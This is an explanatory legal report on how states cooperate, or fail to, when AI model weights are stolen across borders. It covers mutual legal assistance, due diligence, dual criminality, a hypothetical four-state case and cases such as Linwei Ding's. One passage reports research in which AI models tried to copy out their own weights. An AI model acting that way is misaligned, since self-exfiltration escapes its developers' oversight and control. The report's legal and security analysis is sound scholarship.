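# Mutual Legal Assistance and Joint Investigation of Cross-Border AI Model Theft

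## What is AI model theft, and why do investigators need other states?

AI model theft is the unauthorised taking of the files that make a trained AI model work. These files can be sent abroad in minutes, which leaves the copy, the records of the transfer and often the suspect outside the territory where the victim's police have powers. States deal with such crimes through mutual legal assistance (MLA), in which one state formally helps another gather evidence for a criminal case, and through related arrangements such as joint investigations and extradition. Negotiators wrote the treaties behind these arrangements with hacking, fraud and organised crime in mind, so applying them to a stolen model takes some interpretation.

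### Model weights, and why nobody can recall a copy

A large AI model is a set of files containing numbers called weights. Training adjusts the weights, over long runs of computation on very large datasets, until the model gives useful output. Here, as in *Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo, Lahav and colleagues, 2024), a report for the US research organisation RAND, "weights" means all the learnable parameters that training produces. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough computing power can run the model or train it further, for instance to remove its refusals to help with dangerous requests.

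A model's file size is the number of weights multiplied by the bytes each weight takes up. A model with one trillion weights takes up one terabyte at one byte per weight and two terabytes at two bytes. Developers of leading closed models seldom publish their weight counts, so one terabyte is a working figure for a frontier model (one that matches or exceeds the most capable models of its time). That much data fits on a portable drive. Transferring it takes a little over two hours at one gigabit per second and about 13 minutes at ten gigabits per second. Nevo and colleagues suggest physically limiting the bandwidth between the machines that hold weights and the outside world. At one megabit per second, transferring the same terabyte would take about three months.

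Copying a model's weights leaves the original in place, so a laboratory may not notice that it has lost control over who else runs the model. A company that sells access over the internet can close an abusive customer's account, but it cannot switch off a stolen copy, which runs on somebody else's machine without any contact with the developer. Each copy can also be copied again without loss, so police who seize a server cannot tell from the seizure alone whether they have the last one. They cannot promise to recover the model as they might a stolen car, but they can trace copies, ask courts to order deletion, find out who used the model and prosecute.

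A later RAND report contrasts weights with a laboratory's algorithmic insights, which are far harder to contain because they sit in code, documents, messages and people's heads. A developer can keep weights in a few guarded places. If it also monitors those places, investigators should be able to trace a theft to one of them and find a record of it in the logs.

### Three routes

An outsider can break into the systems of the developer or another company that stores the model. Nevo and colleagues identified about 38 distinct ways of attacking weights, most of which can compromise an organisation through a single weakness. They judged that probably only states could carry out about a dozen of them. In 2024 they also considered it infeasible to protect a model that interacts with the internet against the most capable attackers, and thought some of the necessary defences might take five years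 to build. The experts they consulted disagreed widely about what state attackers can do, and the estimates are now more than two years old. Still, government agencies are plausible intruders, and a government is unlikely to help a foreign prosecutor pursue its own staff.

Insiders can steal a model without breaking in because they already have access to it. *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk* (Pistillo, Stix and colleagues, 2026), a memorandum from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, reduces insider risk to two elements, authorised access and a harmful action, whether or not the insider intends the harm. The memorandum is about US national security, but both elements fit an engineer who is authorised to open the weights for work and copies them for another purpose. It mainly argues that AI models now have such access themselves, and it cites research settings in which models tried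 to copy out their own weights. Extradition law has no procedure for an AI suspect, so investigators would have to look for a responsible person or company.

Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another. It copies the original model's abilities but not its weights, so no file leaves the laboratory. The technique is common. Toner (2026), a policy researcher, told the US Senate's judiciary committee that large AI companies routinely distil their own biggest models into cheaper ones, as Google does for its Gemini Flash series, and that academics distil commercial models for research.

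The dispute is about very large-scale distillation against the developer's wishes. *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem* (Uren, 2026) recounts Anthropic's accusation that operators affiliated with the Chinese company Alibaba used more than 25,000 fraudulent accounts to generate 28.8 million exchanges with Anthropic's models between April 22 and June 5, 2026. The US government made a broader accusation in an advisory that the NSA, the US signals intelligence agency, issued with the FBI and the cybersecurity agency CISA. According to CyberScoop, the advisory names six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Alibaba, and says the activity had begun by late 2024. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) reports that the White House worries foreign developers can use distillation to release models that appear to match American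 ones at a fraction of the cost.

Officials and companies often call distillation theft, but an investigator would look for account registrations, payments and query logs, because there is no stolen file to find on a server. Uren describes a grey market of resellers who pass on Chinese customers' queries, hide where they came from and sell the logs to model makers. A company could therefore train on a rival's outputs without opening an account with the rival. It is also much less clear that distillation is a crime.

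### The public record up to December 2026

There is no publicly confirmed case of an intruder or a disloyal employee stealing the weights of a frontier model from its developer. But weights have leaked. By 2024, Nevo and colleagues counted one leak, or "arguably two", that had put a leading model of the day permanently beyond its developer's control. The best-known leak is that of Meta's LLaMA in 2023. Meta gave the weights to approved researchers, and within about a week somebody had posted them for public download. In early 2024, the head of the French developer Mistral confirmed that an employee of a customer with early access had leaked a version of one of its models. Both leaks came through people outside the developer, and neither is known to have led to a prosecution.

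The closest recent case involves an insider but no alleged theft of model weights. In October 2026 the FBI arrested an OpenAI engineer, a Saudi national. OpenAI staff had found an encrypted recorder plugged into the back of a television in an executive conference room, according to the US Department of Justice's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026). The charge is interception of oral communications. In a statement reported in ABC News' *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room* (2026), OpenAI said it had no indications that the engineer took weights, source code or customer data. Forlini's *FBI arrests OpenAI employee accused of planting secret recording device* (2026) reports that neither the company nor the FBI had found evidence of any leak.

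The engineer was arrested on October 9 and held one-way tickets to Saudi Arabia, by way of Istanbul, for October 12, according to *The charged OpenAI engineer had a one-way ticket out of the US* (Constantin, 2026). Prosecutors had asked the court to seal the case, arguing that the engineer had the means to flee and would have a reason to. By mid-October there was no reported plea, and nobody had alleged that a foreign government was involved. Even so, if the arrest had come a few days later, the United States would have needed help from Turkey during the stopover or from Saudi Arabia afterwards.

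Two other cases are related to model theft. In October 2026, criminals broke into systems of Fireworks, a US company that supplies AI infrastructure. They took billing records, access credentials, datasets and other AI-related data, according to *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches* (Greig, 2026), which does not list model weights among the stolen data. A US court convicted the former Google engineer Linwei Ding of stealing AI trade secrets, but a judge partly overturned the conviction in August 2026, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026).

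The lack of a public record of theft is weak evidence that none has happened, because a victim may not know about a theft or may prefer not to disclose it. The law does not always require disclosure, either. LawAI, a legal research institute, argues in a commentary on existing US state laws that their reporting duties depend on contested conditions and will not cover every AI incident. As a result, no court or central authority is publicly known to have handled a request for cooperation over stolen frontier weights. We therefore have to infer how states would respond from comparable cases, such as hacking, trade-secret theft and insiders who flee.

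### Why police stop at the border

International law distinguishes a state's power to make conduct a crime from its power to enforce that law. A state may punish the theft of weights from a laboratory on its territory even if the thief was in another country, but its officers may not go to that country to make the arrest. The Permanent Court of International Justice made this distinction in the *Lotus* case of 1927. It let Turkey try a French ship's officer over a collision on the high seas, but held that a state may not exercise its power on another state's territory unless a rule permits it. The usual permission is the other state's consent. Without it, an arrest abroad breaches that state's sovereignty, and the officers may be guilty of kidnapping under local law.

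The same rule applies to a physical search of a foreign data centre. Its application to remote access is more contested. One argument is that an officer who logs in from their own country never crosses a border, and that where a cloud company stores a file can seem arbitrary. The opposing argument is that the search still takes effect on a machine in another state, whose law protects the people who use it.

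A case from 2000 shows the risk of collecting evidence abroad without the other state's consent. FBI agents lured two Russian hackers to Seattle with a sham job interview, captured their passwords and downloaded data from their servers in Russia. A US judge admitted the evidence, but Russia's security service opened a criminal case against one of the agents for unauthorised access.

### The forms of help

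A state can consent case by case, or bind itself in advance by treaty. The state that asks for help is called the requesting state, and the state it asks is called the requested state.

The quickest form of cooperation is direct contact between police forces. An officer calls a counterpart abroad, perhaps through Interpol or a liaison officer at an embassy, and asks for information that can be obtained without legal compulsion, such as whether an internet address belongs to a local hosting company. This can take minutes, but police normally cannot use it to force a company to open its records, and a court may later refuse to accept the answer as evidence.

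MLA can compel a company in another state to produce evidence, but it is slow. A prosecutor drafts a request that describes the offence and the evidence sought. The prosecutor sends it to their own state's central authority, the office, often in the justice ministry, that handles such requests. That office forwards it to the central authority of the requested state, where officials check it against the treaty and their own law. They often also require dual criminality, meaning that the conduct must be a crime in both states. If they agree, a local court or prosecutor orders the hosting company to produce the data, which is sent back through the same offices. Because this can take months and companies routinely delete logs, investigators try to send a preservation request first, asking that specified data be kept while they prepare the formal request.

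Direct orders to service providers reduce or remove the role of foreign authorities. If a cloud company does business in the investigating state, a court there may be able to order it to hand over data it controls but stores abroad. A provider with no presence in that state can ignore such an order unless a treaty or its own country's law gives the order force.

When a case will require many exchanges of evidence, states can set up a joint investigation team. Investigators from two or more countries work on the same case under a written agreement and can share evidence directly instead of sending a new request for every item.

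All of these deal mainly with evidence, whereas in extradition the state where a suspect is located surrenders them to the state that wants to hold the trial.

### The example of States A to D

Each of these forms can be tested against the same invented case. An engineer at a laboratory in State A copies one terabyte of weights to a rented server in State B, and from there to another in State C. A company in State D later runs the model. The engineer is a national of D and travels home through B. An intelligence agency of D may have been involved, but nobody has proof.

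States A and B are parties to the Budapest Convention, the Council of Europe's 2001 cybercrime treaty, which is also open to states outside Europe. States C and D have joined only the UN Convention against Cybercrime, which the General Assembly adopted in December 2024. The example assumes that each treaty is in force for the states that have joined it.

| State | What investigators would look for there | Treaty | Cybercrime treaty shared with A |
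|---|---|---|---|
| A | The original weights and the laboratory's access logs | Budapest Convention | – |
| B | The first server, its rental records, and the engineer in transit | Budapest Convention | Budapest Convention |
| C | The second server and any later transfers | UN Convention | None |
| D | The company running the model, the engineer once home, and the agency's part | UN Convention | None |

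A can request help from B under a treaty that binds them both. The first server is in B, and the engineer may be there too for a few hours. But the server may be empty by the time anyone looks. The copy in use is in D, and the record of how it got there is probably in C. Unless a bilateral treaty or some other agreement applies, A has no legal basis for demanding help from C or D. B is no better placed, because it shares no cybercrime treaty with either of them. C and D must assist each other, but the laboratory is in neither state, and D may have reasons not to ask C for help.

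## Must a state help investigate if no treaty requires it?

Without a treaty, a state generally has no duty to extradite or provide MLA. It may still help, and many states do, out of courtesy or because they expect the same in return. PILON, a network of law officers from Pacific island countries, describes this reciprocity as a long-established principle between countries, but it does not create a duty to help. In *Factor v. Laubenheimer* (1933), the US Supreme Court said that a government may voluntarily surrender a fugitive if its own law allows, but another government has a right to demand the surrender only under a treaty.

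States also generally have no obligation to cooperate in investigating and prosecuting cybercrime unless a treaty or another rule of international law requires it, according to Rule 13 of the *Tallinn Manual 2.0* (2017), as quoted in Jensen's article *The Tallinn Manual 2.0* (2017). The manual is a restatement of the international law on cyber operations by a group of legal experts, including Jensen, convened by a NATO-accredited centre in Estonia.

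In the example, State A can therefore write to State C through its embassy and ask for the second server's records. C may refuse without giving reasons. Even if C's justice ministry wants to help, it has only the powers C's law gives it, and some states' laws allow compulsory searches for a foreign case only under a treaty.

A duty might also come from customary international law, the rules that states follow in practice because they accept them as law. These rules can bind a state that has signed no treaty. A might be able to rely on the rule of due diligence, which requires a state to take reasonable steps to stop people from using its territory to harm other states. If due diligence includes investigating, C and D owe A some help even without a treaty.

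### The Corfu Channel judgment

On October 22, 1946, two British destroyers struck mines in Albanian waters and 44 sailors died. In *The Corfu Channel Case* (1949), the International Court of Justice could not establish who had laid the mines, but it held Albania responsible. The court concluded that Albania must have known about the minefield because it kept a close watch on the strait. Albania therefore had to warn shipping, partly because no state may knowingly let others use its territory for "acts contrary to the rights of other States". Its lookouts reported the ships nearly two hours before the first explosion, but the authorities did not warn them.

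The judges also considered what a state must do afterwards. They noted that Greece had appointed a commission of inquiry, whereas Albania had not begun "the judicial investigation incumbent, in such a case, on the territorial sovereign". They wrote that a state cannot answer a request for an explanation simply by pleading ignorance, and that it may have to give details, "up to a certain point", of how it has used its means of inquiry.

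A government looking for a stolen model could quote both passages. But the judges treated Albania's failure to investigate as evidence that it had known about the mines. They held Albania liable for failing to warn the ships, and did not hold that failing to investigate was a separate breach.

Albania's inaction also did not entitle Britain to collect the evidence itself. Three weeks after the explosions, the Royal Navy swept the strait without Albania's consent and sent two mines to Malta for examination. The International Court of Justice accepted Albania's "complete failure to carry out its duties after the explosions" as an extenuating circumstance, but held that the sweep had violated Albanian sovereignty. By analogy, A could not justify hacking into the server in C by arguing that C had ignored its letters.

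### Does a duty to stop harm include a duty to investigate it?

The Tallinn experts turned the Corfu principle into two rules. Under Rule 6, a state must exercise due diligence so that nobody uses its territory for cyber operations that affect other states' rights and have serious adverse consequences for them. Under Rule 7, it must take all feasible measures to end such an operation. The duty begins when the state knows of the harm or should have known. According to Jensen, the experts did not think a state has to monitor its networks or take preventive measures. They could not say exactly which consequences are "serious", though they agreed that physical damage is not required.

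Rule 7 applies to operations that are still under way. Complying with it involves some investigation, because a state that receives a complaint has to find the machine before it can stop the operation. Once the operation has ended, that reason for investigating disappears, and Rule 13 points against a separate duty to help.

Buchan (2016), in *Cyberspace, Non-State Actors and the Obligation to Prevent Transboundary Harm*, reads customary international law more broadly. He argues that a state must have laws and institutions capable of preventing and punishing harmful cyber conduct, and must use them with reasonable care against threats it knows or should know about. In his view, this duty includes investigating and, where appropriate, punishing offenders, because punishment deters future ones. He also applies the duty to states that an operation only passes through, by analogy with arms trafficking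 through Nicaragua.

His standard requires an investigation to be serious and not a mere formality. That wording comes from *Velásquez Rodríguez*, a 1988 judgment of the Inter-American Court of Human Rights about a disappearance in Honduras. The court was applying a treaty that protects individuals, so the judgment is weak support for a duty owed to a foreign government over a company's files.

Kenny (2023) argues that due diligence does not create obligations by itself but is a standard of care attached to particular rules. On this view, the underlying rule in Corfu Channel was the right of ships to innocent passage. That reading seems too narrow, because the judges listed the obligation concerning territory separately from the freedom of maritime communication. Kenny also notes that the International Court of Justice, in its 2007 judgment on the Bosnian genocide, warned against applying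 one treaty's duty to prevent to another treaty. Kenny's objection is more convincing against a duty to investigate, for which the Corfu Channel judgment offers little more than a remark about evidence.

### What governments accept

The *Due diligence* page from CCDCOE, the centre that hosted the Tallinn project, collects governments' published positions. France, Germany, Japan, Norway, Sweden and the African Union are among those that accept a binding duty of due diligence in cyberspace. Fewer address investigation or assistance, and they disagree with one another.

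| State and year | Binding duty in cyberspace? | Position on investigating or helping |
|---|---|---|
| Austria, 2024 | Yes | A state that refuses to investigate after notice can breach the duty |
| Switzerland, 2021 | Yes | A state must help intercept and trace the incident |
| Czech Republic, 2024 | Yes | The duty might include informing and cooperating |
| Estonia, 2021 | Yes | States should strive to offer support on request, for instance by sharing data or investigating |
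| Italy, 2021 | Yes | States should share information but have no general obligation to do so |
| Canada, 2022 | Undecided | A state that knows of an operation should stop it if it is ongoing or imminent |
| New Zealand, 2020 | Not yet convinced | Any duty should require actual knowledge |
| Israel, 2020 | No | National cyber emergency teams already cooperate voluntarily |
| United Kingdom, 2021 | No | Practicable steps against harmful activity are important but voluntary |
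| United States, 2021 | No general duty identified | A state notified of harmful activity "must take reasonable steps" |

Austria's position is the most useful to A. It gives the example of a criminal group that encrypts the files of another state's foreign ministry and demands a ransom. The state where the group operates violates its duty when it rejects a notification and refuses to investigate. However, the attack in this example is still in progress and the victim is a government ministry. Austria does not discuss a completed theft from a company.

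A duty to investigate would not require MLA either. D's police could satisfy it by opening a case at home and keeping the evidence there. A requirement to preserve logs is easier to derive from this duty, because a state that must find out what happened can hardly let a hosting company delete them. That is an inference, and none of the passages CCDCOE collects mentions preserving logs.

The states that doubt a general duty exists include the United States and the United Kingdom, both of which have leading AI laboratories to protect. If the United States were in A's position, D could quote the American statement that there is no such duty. The United States could reply by quoting its own statement about notified states, but it would be asking D to accept as law a rule that the United States itself has declined to recognise.

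### Is stealing a model contrary to another state's rights?

Where states accept a duty of due diligence, it covers only acts contrary to another state's rights. A thief acting privately breaks criminal law but generally not international law. Buchan therefore asks whether the act would have been internationally wrongful if a state had committed it. The answer is contested for espionage. According to an analysis in Just Security, Austria and China treat cyber espionage as unlawful, while Canada, New Zealand and the United States have argued that international law does not regulate pure espionage.

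Kurosaki (2026), in *The AI Sovereignty Paradox*, applies the competing views of sovereignty to model weights. Most Western states that accept sovereignty as a rule count a cyber intrusion as a violation only if it causes physical damage or loss of functionality, or interferes with inherently governmental functions. Stealing weights usually does none of these, because the original model keeps working. France and the African Union treat a state's unauthorised access as a violation in itself, so on their view a theft by hacking would be a violation.

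The existing rules may cover an insider more easily than a remote hacker. Jensen reports that most of the Tallinn experts thought a state violates another's sovereignty if it carries out cyber espionage while physically present in the other's territory. The engineer in the example copied the weights inside A. That might be enough on Buchan's test, even without proof that D's agency was involved, but this reading stretches a rule about state agents to cover a private thief.

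A would still have to show serious adverse consequences. It could point to the lost value of the model and to the danger that someone would remove its safeguards. No government has said publicly whether that meets the threshold.

### The voluntary UN norms

Governments have also made commitments they do not regard as law. In 2015 a UN group of government experts agreed on 11 voluntary norms for states' use of information and communications technologies (ICTs), and the General Assembly endorsed their report by consensus. A second group restated the norms in 2021 and explained what each involves.

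Under norm 13(d), on crime, states should consider how best to exchange information, assist each other and prosecute criminal use of ICTs. Model theft easily falls within the norm, but it commits states to little more than considering the matter.

Under norm 13(c), states should not knowingly allow their territory to be used for internationally wrongful acts involving ICTs. The 2021 explanation adds that a state notified of such an act should acknowledge the notice and make every reasonable effort to help establish whether a wrongful act has occurred. This comes close to a promise to investigate, but it is voluntary and raises the same question of whether copying a model is internationally wrongful.

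Under norm 13(h), states should respond to appropriate requests for assistance from a state whose critical infrastructure is under malicious ICT attack, and to requests to mitigate such activity coming from their own territory. A state can respond by refusing, and an ordinary software company would not normally count as critical infrastructure.

An AI laboratory might count as critical infrastructure, because the 2021 report leaves each state to decide which of its infrastructure is critical. Kurosaki notes that a US executive order of June 2026 directs federal agencies to prioritise the cyber defence of AI systems as critical national infrastructure. The United Kingdom designated data centres as critical national infrastructure in 2024, and a British plan calls AI computing infrastructure "critical strategic assets". A state with such a policy can reasonably invoke the norm when somebody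 steals weights, particularly if it announced the designation before the theft. D might still reply that the norm is meant for attacks that disrupt essential services, such as power or hospitals, and that the laboratory never stopped working.

### States B and D, before and after the copy arrives

Suppose A's laboratory notices the theft while the weights are still leaving the server in B. B has treaty duties to A under the Budapest Convention, but customary international law alone might require it to act. If B accepts a duty of due diligence and the harm is serious enough, B should try to have the hosting company cut the connection once A notifies it.

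At one gigabit per second, B would have about as long to stop the transfer as Albania had to warn the ships, but at ten gigabits it would have only minutes. B does not breach the duty if it tries and fails, because due diligence is an obligation of conduct, not of result. Before A calls, B probably does not know about the transfer and so has no duty to stop it.

Once the copy has moved on to C, B has no operation left to stop. B still has the rental records and connection logs and perhaps, for a few hours, the engineer. Rule 7 does not clearly require B to do anything with them. B should investigate on Buchan's view, and help with tracing on Switzerland's. None of these views would oblige B to surrender the engineer to A.

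D owes even less while the copy is still being transferred, unless someone in D is directing the download. A can warn D that a stolen model is coming. Most positions reject a duty to monitor networks, but Ireland's includes a duty to take reasonable preventive measures against an identifiable risk, and a warning that names the company might be specific enough. Japan presumes that a state must use its influence over people it supports if another state credibly warns that they may be involved in a cyber operation with serious consequences. This presumption could apply if D funds the company.

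After the copy arrives, A would argue that the company's daily use of the model is a continuing operation that D must end. D would answer that the theft is over and only its effects continue, and the law of state responsibility also makes this distinction. D seems to have the better argument if the company only runs the model for its own customers, because nothing is then happening to any computer in A. If the company uses the model to attack systems in A, Rule 7 would apply to those attacks, whether or not the model was stolen.

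D may also ignore A's questions. The International Court of Justice allowed a victim state that cannot reach the evidence to rely more freely on circumstantial proof, as long as the inferences leave no room for reasonable doubt. D's silence could help show that it knew about the theft.

If A can also prove a breach of due diligence, some states accept that it may take countermeasures, which are otherwise unlawful steps meant to make D comply. The Czech Republic's *Position paper on the application of international law in cyberspace* treats a manifest breach as grounds for a response under the law of state responsibility, and Switzerland expressly mentions countermeasures. A could, for example, suspend a technology agreement with D until D opens an inquiry, but it would still have no right to the company's server logs.

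## Is taking model weights a crime in both countries?

Even when a treaty requires a state to help another, it can often refuse if the conduct would not be a crime under its own law. This condition, called dual criminality, protects people from being searched or arrested for something that is legal where they live. It is usually met when someone hacks into a laboratory, because nearly every state with a computer-crime law punishes hacking. It is harder to meet when an employee copies files they were allowed to open for work, and harder still for distillation.

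### How the test works

Officials and judges compare conduct, not the names of offences. They ask whether the conduct described in the request would be a crime under the requested state's law if it had happened there. In *Collins v. Loisel* (1922), an extradition case, the US Supreme Court held that the act must be criminal in both countries, but that the two offences need not have the same name or exactly the same scope. "Theft of trade secrets" in State A can therefore match "fraud by abuse of position" in State B.

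Extradition can be allowed on one charge and refused on another from the same affair. The United States sought the extradition of Ian Norris, a former chief executive of the British company Morgan Crucible, for fixing prices and for obstructing the investigation. In 2008 the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, held that judges should consider all the conduct described in the request. But price-fixing alone had not been a crime in Britain at the time, so Norris could not be extradited for it. The obstruction charges matched British offences, and Britain extradited him on those in 2010.

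Both cybercrime conventions adopt the conduct test (article 25 of the Budapest Convention and article 35 of the UN Convention). Neither requires dual criminality for ordinary MLA. The Budapest Convention lets the requested state apply the condition if its own law or another treaty provides for it. The UN Convention lets a state refuse for lack of dual criminality or help anyway. However, extradition under either convention requires that both states punish the offence.

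The rule for preservation requests is less strict. A state cannot require dual criminality before preserving data if the case concerns an offence that the convention defines. For other offences, it may reserve the right to refuse if it expects to be unable to hand over the data later.

Neither convention defines an offence of trade-secret theft, so a request about an insider may fall outside the generous rule, though the wider duties to assist can still cover it. The Budapest Convention covers electronic evidence of any crime, and the UN Convention covers other crimes if they carry a maximum sentence of at least four years.

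### The nearest offences

No court has publicly applied any of the offences below to stolen frontier weights, so any claim that an offence covers such theft is an inference from its wording. "USC" is the United States Code, the collection of federal statutes.

| Law | An outsider breaks in | An insider copies files they may open | Distillation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Budapest Convention | Illegal access (art. 2), interception (art. 3), data interference (art. 4) | Data interference if the insider deletes logs; perhaps copyright infringement (art. 10) | Perhaps computer-related fraud (art. 8) |
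| UN Convention | Illegal access (art. 7), interception (art. 8), data interference (art. 9) | Data interference if the insider deletes logs | Perhaps theft or fraud using a computer system (art. 13) |
| United States | Computer intrusion (18 USC 1030), trade-secret theft (1832), economic espionage (1831) | Trade-secret theft, economic espionage | Perhaps wire fraud (1343) |
| United Kingdom | Unauthorised access (Computer Misuse Act 1990) | Fraud by abuse of position (Fraud Act 2006); obtaining trade secrets for a foreign power (National Security Act 2023) | Perhaps fraud by false representation (Fraud Act 2006) |
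| China | Illegally obtaining computer data (Criminal Law art. 285), infringing trade secrets (art. 219) | Infringing trade secrets; supplying them to recipients abroad (art. 219-1) | Perhaps illegally obtaining computer data |
| European Union | Illegal access, interception and data interference (Directive 2013/40) | No EU-wide offence; some national laws, such as Germany's, punish trade-secret theft | No EU-wide offence; perhaps national fraud law |

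Illegal access is the easiest offence to match between the two countries, because both conventions require their parties to make it a crime. Interception applies if a thief captures the weights as they are sent between machines. Data interference means damaging, deleting, altering or suppressing data, so copying the weights doesn't qualify. Wiping the access logs afterwards does, and that gives investigators a second ground for a request.

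Copyright is less promising. Article 10 of the Budapest Convention covers only wilful infringement on a commercial scale, and the UN Convention has no equivalent. US copyright law protects only what a human author has created, and an automatic process sets the numbers in a model. A laboratory may therefore own copyright in its training code but not in the weights.

### An insider who had permission

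In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), a police sergeant in Georgia had searched a licence-plate database in return for money. He was allowed to use the database, but only for police work. The Supreme Court held 6–3 that he had not violated section 1030. A person exceeds authorised access by obtaining information from files, folders or databases that are off limits to them, not by using permitted access for an improper purpose. The Court called this a "gates-up-or-down" test.

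The engineer in A had permission to open the weights, so under US law the copying would probably not be illegal access. That would change if the engineer used a colleague's password or reached a store that their own account could not open. A laboratory can therefore strengthen a future case by letting engineers run the model without letting them read the weight files. Anyone who then extracted the files would probably have accessed them illegally. The Court did not decide whether a written policy is enough to put files off limits or whether a technical barrier is required.

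British courts faced almost the same facts in *DPP v. Bignell* (1997), in which police officers obtained car details from the national police computer for private reasons, and likewise found no unauthorised access. Two years later, the House of Lords set a limit in *Allison*, a US extradition case. An American Express employee in Florida was allowed to open only the customer accounts assigned to her, but she opened others and passed on the data. The Lords held that permission to see some data does not extend to other data of the same kind.

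China's national prosecution office takes a broader view. In a guiding case published in 2017, it treated logging in with a valid password as intrusion when the login exceeded the user's authorisation. If D's law resembles China's, the engineer's conduct could be a computer offence there, which would satisfy dual criminality even though A charges it as trade-secret theft.

The nearest US precedent for the engineer's conduct is probably the case of Sergey Aleynikov, a Goldman Sachs programmer who uploaded more than 500,000 lines of the bank's trading code to a server in Germany in 2009. The trial judge dismissed the computer-intrusion charge because Goldman had given him access to the code. A jury convicted him on the remaining charges, but an appeals court overturned the verdict in 2012. It held that the code was not a physical good, as an older statute required, and that the trading system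 was not made for sale. Congress then amended section 1832 to cover secrets related to any product or service used or intended for use in interstate or foreign commerce, wording that fits a model that serves paying customers.

Weights should also count as a trade secret if the owner takes reasonable measures to keep them secret and they have economic value because others do not have them. Closed frontier models seem to meet both conditions easily, but a model whose developer has published the weights meets neither.

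If B's law resembles Britain's, it has no general offence of stealing trade secrets. In *Oxford v. Moss* (1979), an English court held that a student who took an exam paper to read it had not stolen the information, because confidential information is not property under the law of theft. The National Security Act 2023 created a trade-secret offence, but it covers only conduct connected to a foreign power. That leaves fraud by abuse of position, which applies to someone who has a duty to protect another's financial interests and dishonestly abuses that position to make a gain or cause a loss.

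A request to such a state should therefore explain the engineer's duties to the laboratory, what the engineer hoped to earn and what the laboratory stood to lose. A request stating only that an employee "stole a trade secret" might leave out the facts B needs.

### Is distillation a crime?

Distillation does not take the weights themselves, so a prosecutor would need an offence that covers how the customer obtained the outputs. Developers' terms of service commonly forbid customers to use outputs to train competing models, but breaking a contract is normally a civil matter. In *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016), the federal appeals court for the western United States held that violating a website's terms is not by itself unauthorised access, but that continuing to access the site after the owner has expressly withdrawn permission can be. That rule might cover the operators whom Anthropic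 accuses of using fraudulent accounts if they kept returning after Anthropic had banned them.

A trade-secret charge is weaker. The developer sends the model's outputs to the customer, so they are hardly secret, and US civil law treats reverse engineering as a legitimate way to discover a competitor's secret. But in *Compulife Software v. Newman* (2020), another federal appeals court held that using a bot to harvest millions of insurance quotes from a public website could be misappropriation, even though anybody could look up a single quote. A developer could make the same argument about millions of exchanges with its model. *Compulife* was a civil case, however, and a prosecutor would have to prove the point beyond reasonable doubt.

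Fraud seems the best fit where operators open accounts under false names. The Supreme Court held in *Kousisis v. United States* (2025) that prosecutors need not prove that the victim suffered an economic loss. They must still show that the lie was meant to obtain money or property, and whether a model's answers count as property is unsettled. The fraud articles in both conventions require a loss of property, which would be hard to show if the operators paid for every query.

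A US request to China would also require the conduct to be a crime under Chinese law, and there is a possible precedent. In 2017 a Beijing court convicted a company and several of its staff of illegally obtaining computer data. They had used forged device identifiers to get past the checks on ByteDance's servers and collect its videos. An operator who disguises Chinese customers to get around a US developer's regional restrictions is doing something similar. It is unclear whether a Chinese prosecutor would apply the precedent to benefit a US company.

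The US agencies' advisory of September 2026 does not resolve these questions. Townsend (2026), in *US Agencies Warn China Is Systematically Extracting Frontier AI Capabilities*, calls distillation an "attack", but that is a computer security term, and an advisory does not charge anyone with a crime. The six companies the advisory names could respond that distillation is an ordinary technique, although US developers mostly use it on their own models. A company that bought query logs from a reseller could add that it never deceived the developer.

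If A asks for help over distillation, it would do better to describe false identities, evaded bans and payments than to allege the theft of a model's abilities. Using false identities might be a crime in D, but learning from another model's answers probably is not.

### The Linwei Ding case

Linwei Ding took Google's AI secrets while preparing to run a company in China. According to the Justice Department's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*, he uploaded more than 2,000 pages of confidential material to a personal cloud account between about May 2022 and April 2023. The pages described Google's specialised AI chips, its network cards and the software that joins thousands of chips into a supercomputer for training and running large models. The Justice Department does not mention model weights.

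Ding copied text from internal documents into the notes application on a company laptop, converted the notes to PDF files and uploaded them, according to Courthouse News' *Judge skeptical of economic espionage charges in ex-Google engineer’s AI secrets case*. The article reports a larger total of 1,255 documents and an estimated 14,000 pages, perhaps because that figure includes files without trade secrets. In December 2023, less than two weeks before resigning, Ding downloaded the material to a personal computer.

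On January 29, 2026, a jury in San Francisco convicted Ding on seven counts of trade-secret theft and seven of economic espionage, one of each for every category of secret. None of the 14 counts alleged illegal access to a computer. Both offences cover taking a trade secret, but economic espionage also requires that the thief intended or knew that the theft would benefit a foreign government, or a body or agent acting for one.

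In August 2026 the trial judge, Vince Chhabria, set aside the seven espionage convictions for insufficient evidence on that point but upheld the seven for theft, Reuters reported. The Next Web's *Ex-Google engineer’s espionage convictions overturned, theft convictions stand* attributes the ruling to the difference between Chinese companies and the Chinese state, but the timing of the evidence also mattered. Prosecutors had evidence that Ding wanted to work with two entities controlled by China's government and had applied for a government-sponsored talent programme in Shanghai, but it dated from late 2023.

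At a hearing before the ruling, Chhabria said it was very hard to infer what Ding intended in April from what he did in September or October. The prosecutors replied that the uploads and the December download were part of one continuing scheme. But they had not told the jury that the download was itself a theft, and the judge would not let them change their case afterwards. The acquittal did not depend on whether Beijing had ordered the theft. Courthouse News reported that Chhabria had held in an earlier ruling that section 1831 does not require a foreign government to have sponsored or coordinated the theft.

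Chhabria sentenced Ding on September 1 to one day less than a year in prison, two years of supervised release and nearly $190,000 in restitution (Miller, 2026, *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*). Ding is appealing his conviction (MLex, *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*), and the Justice Department is appealing to have the espionage verdicts restored (ABC News, 2026, *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex-Google engineer*).

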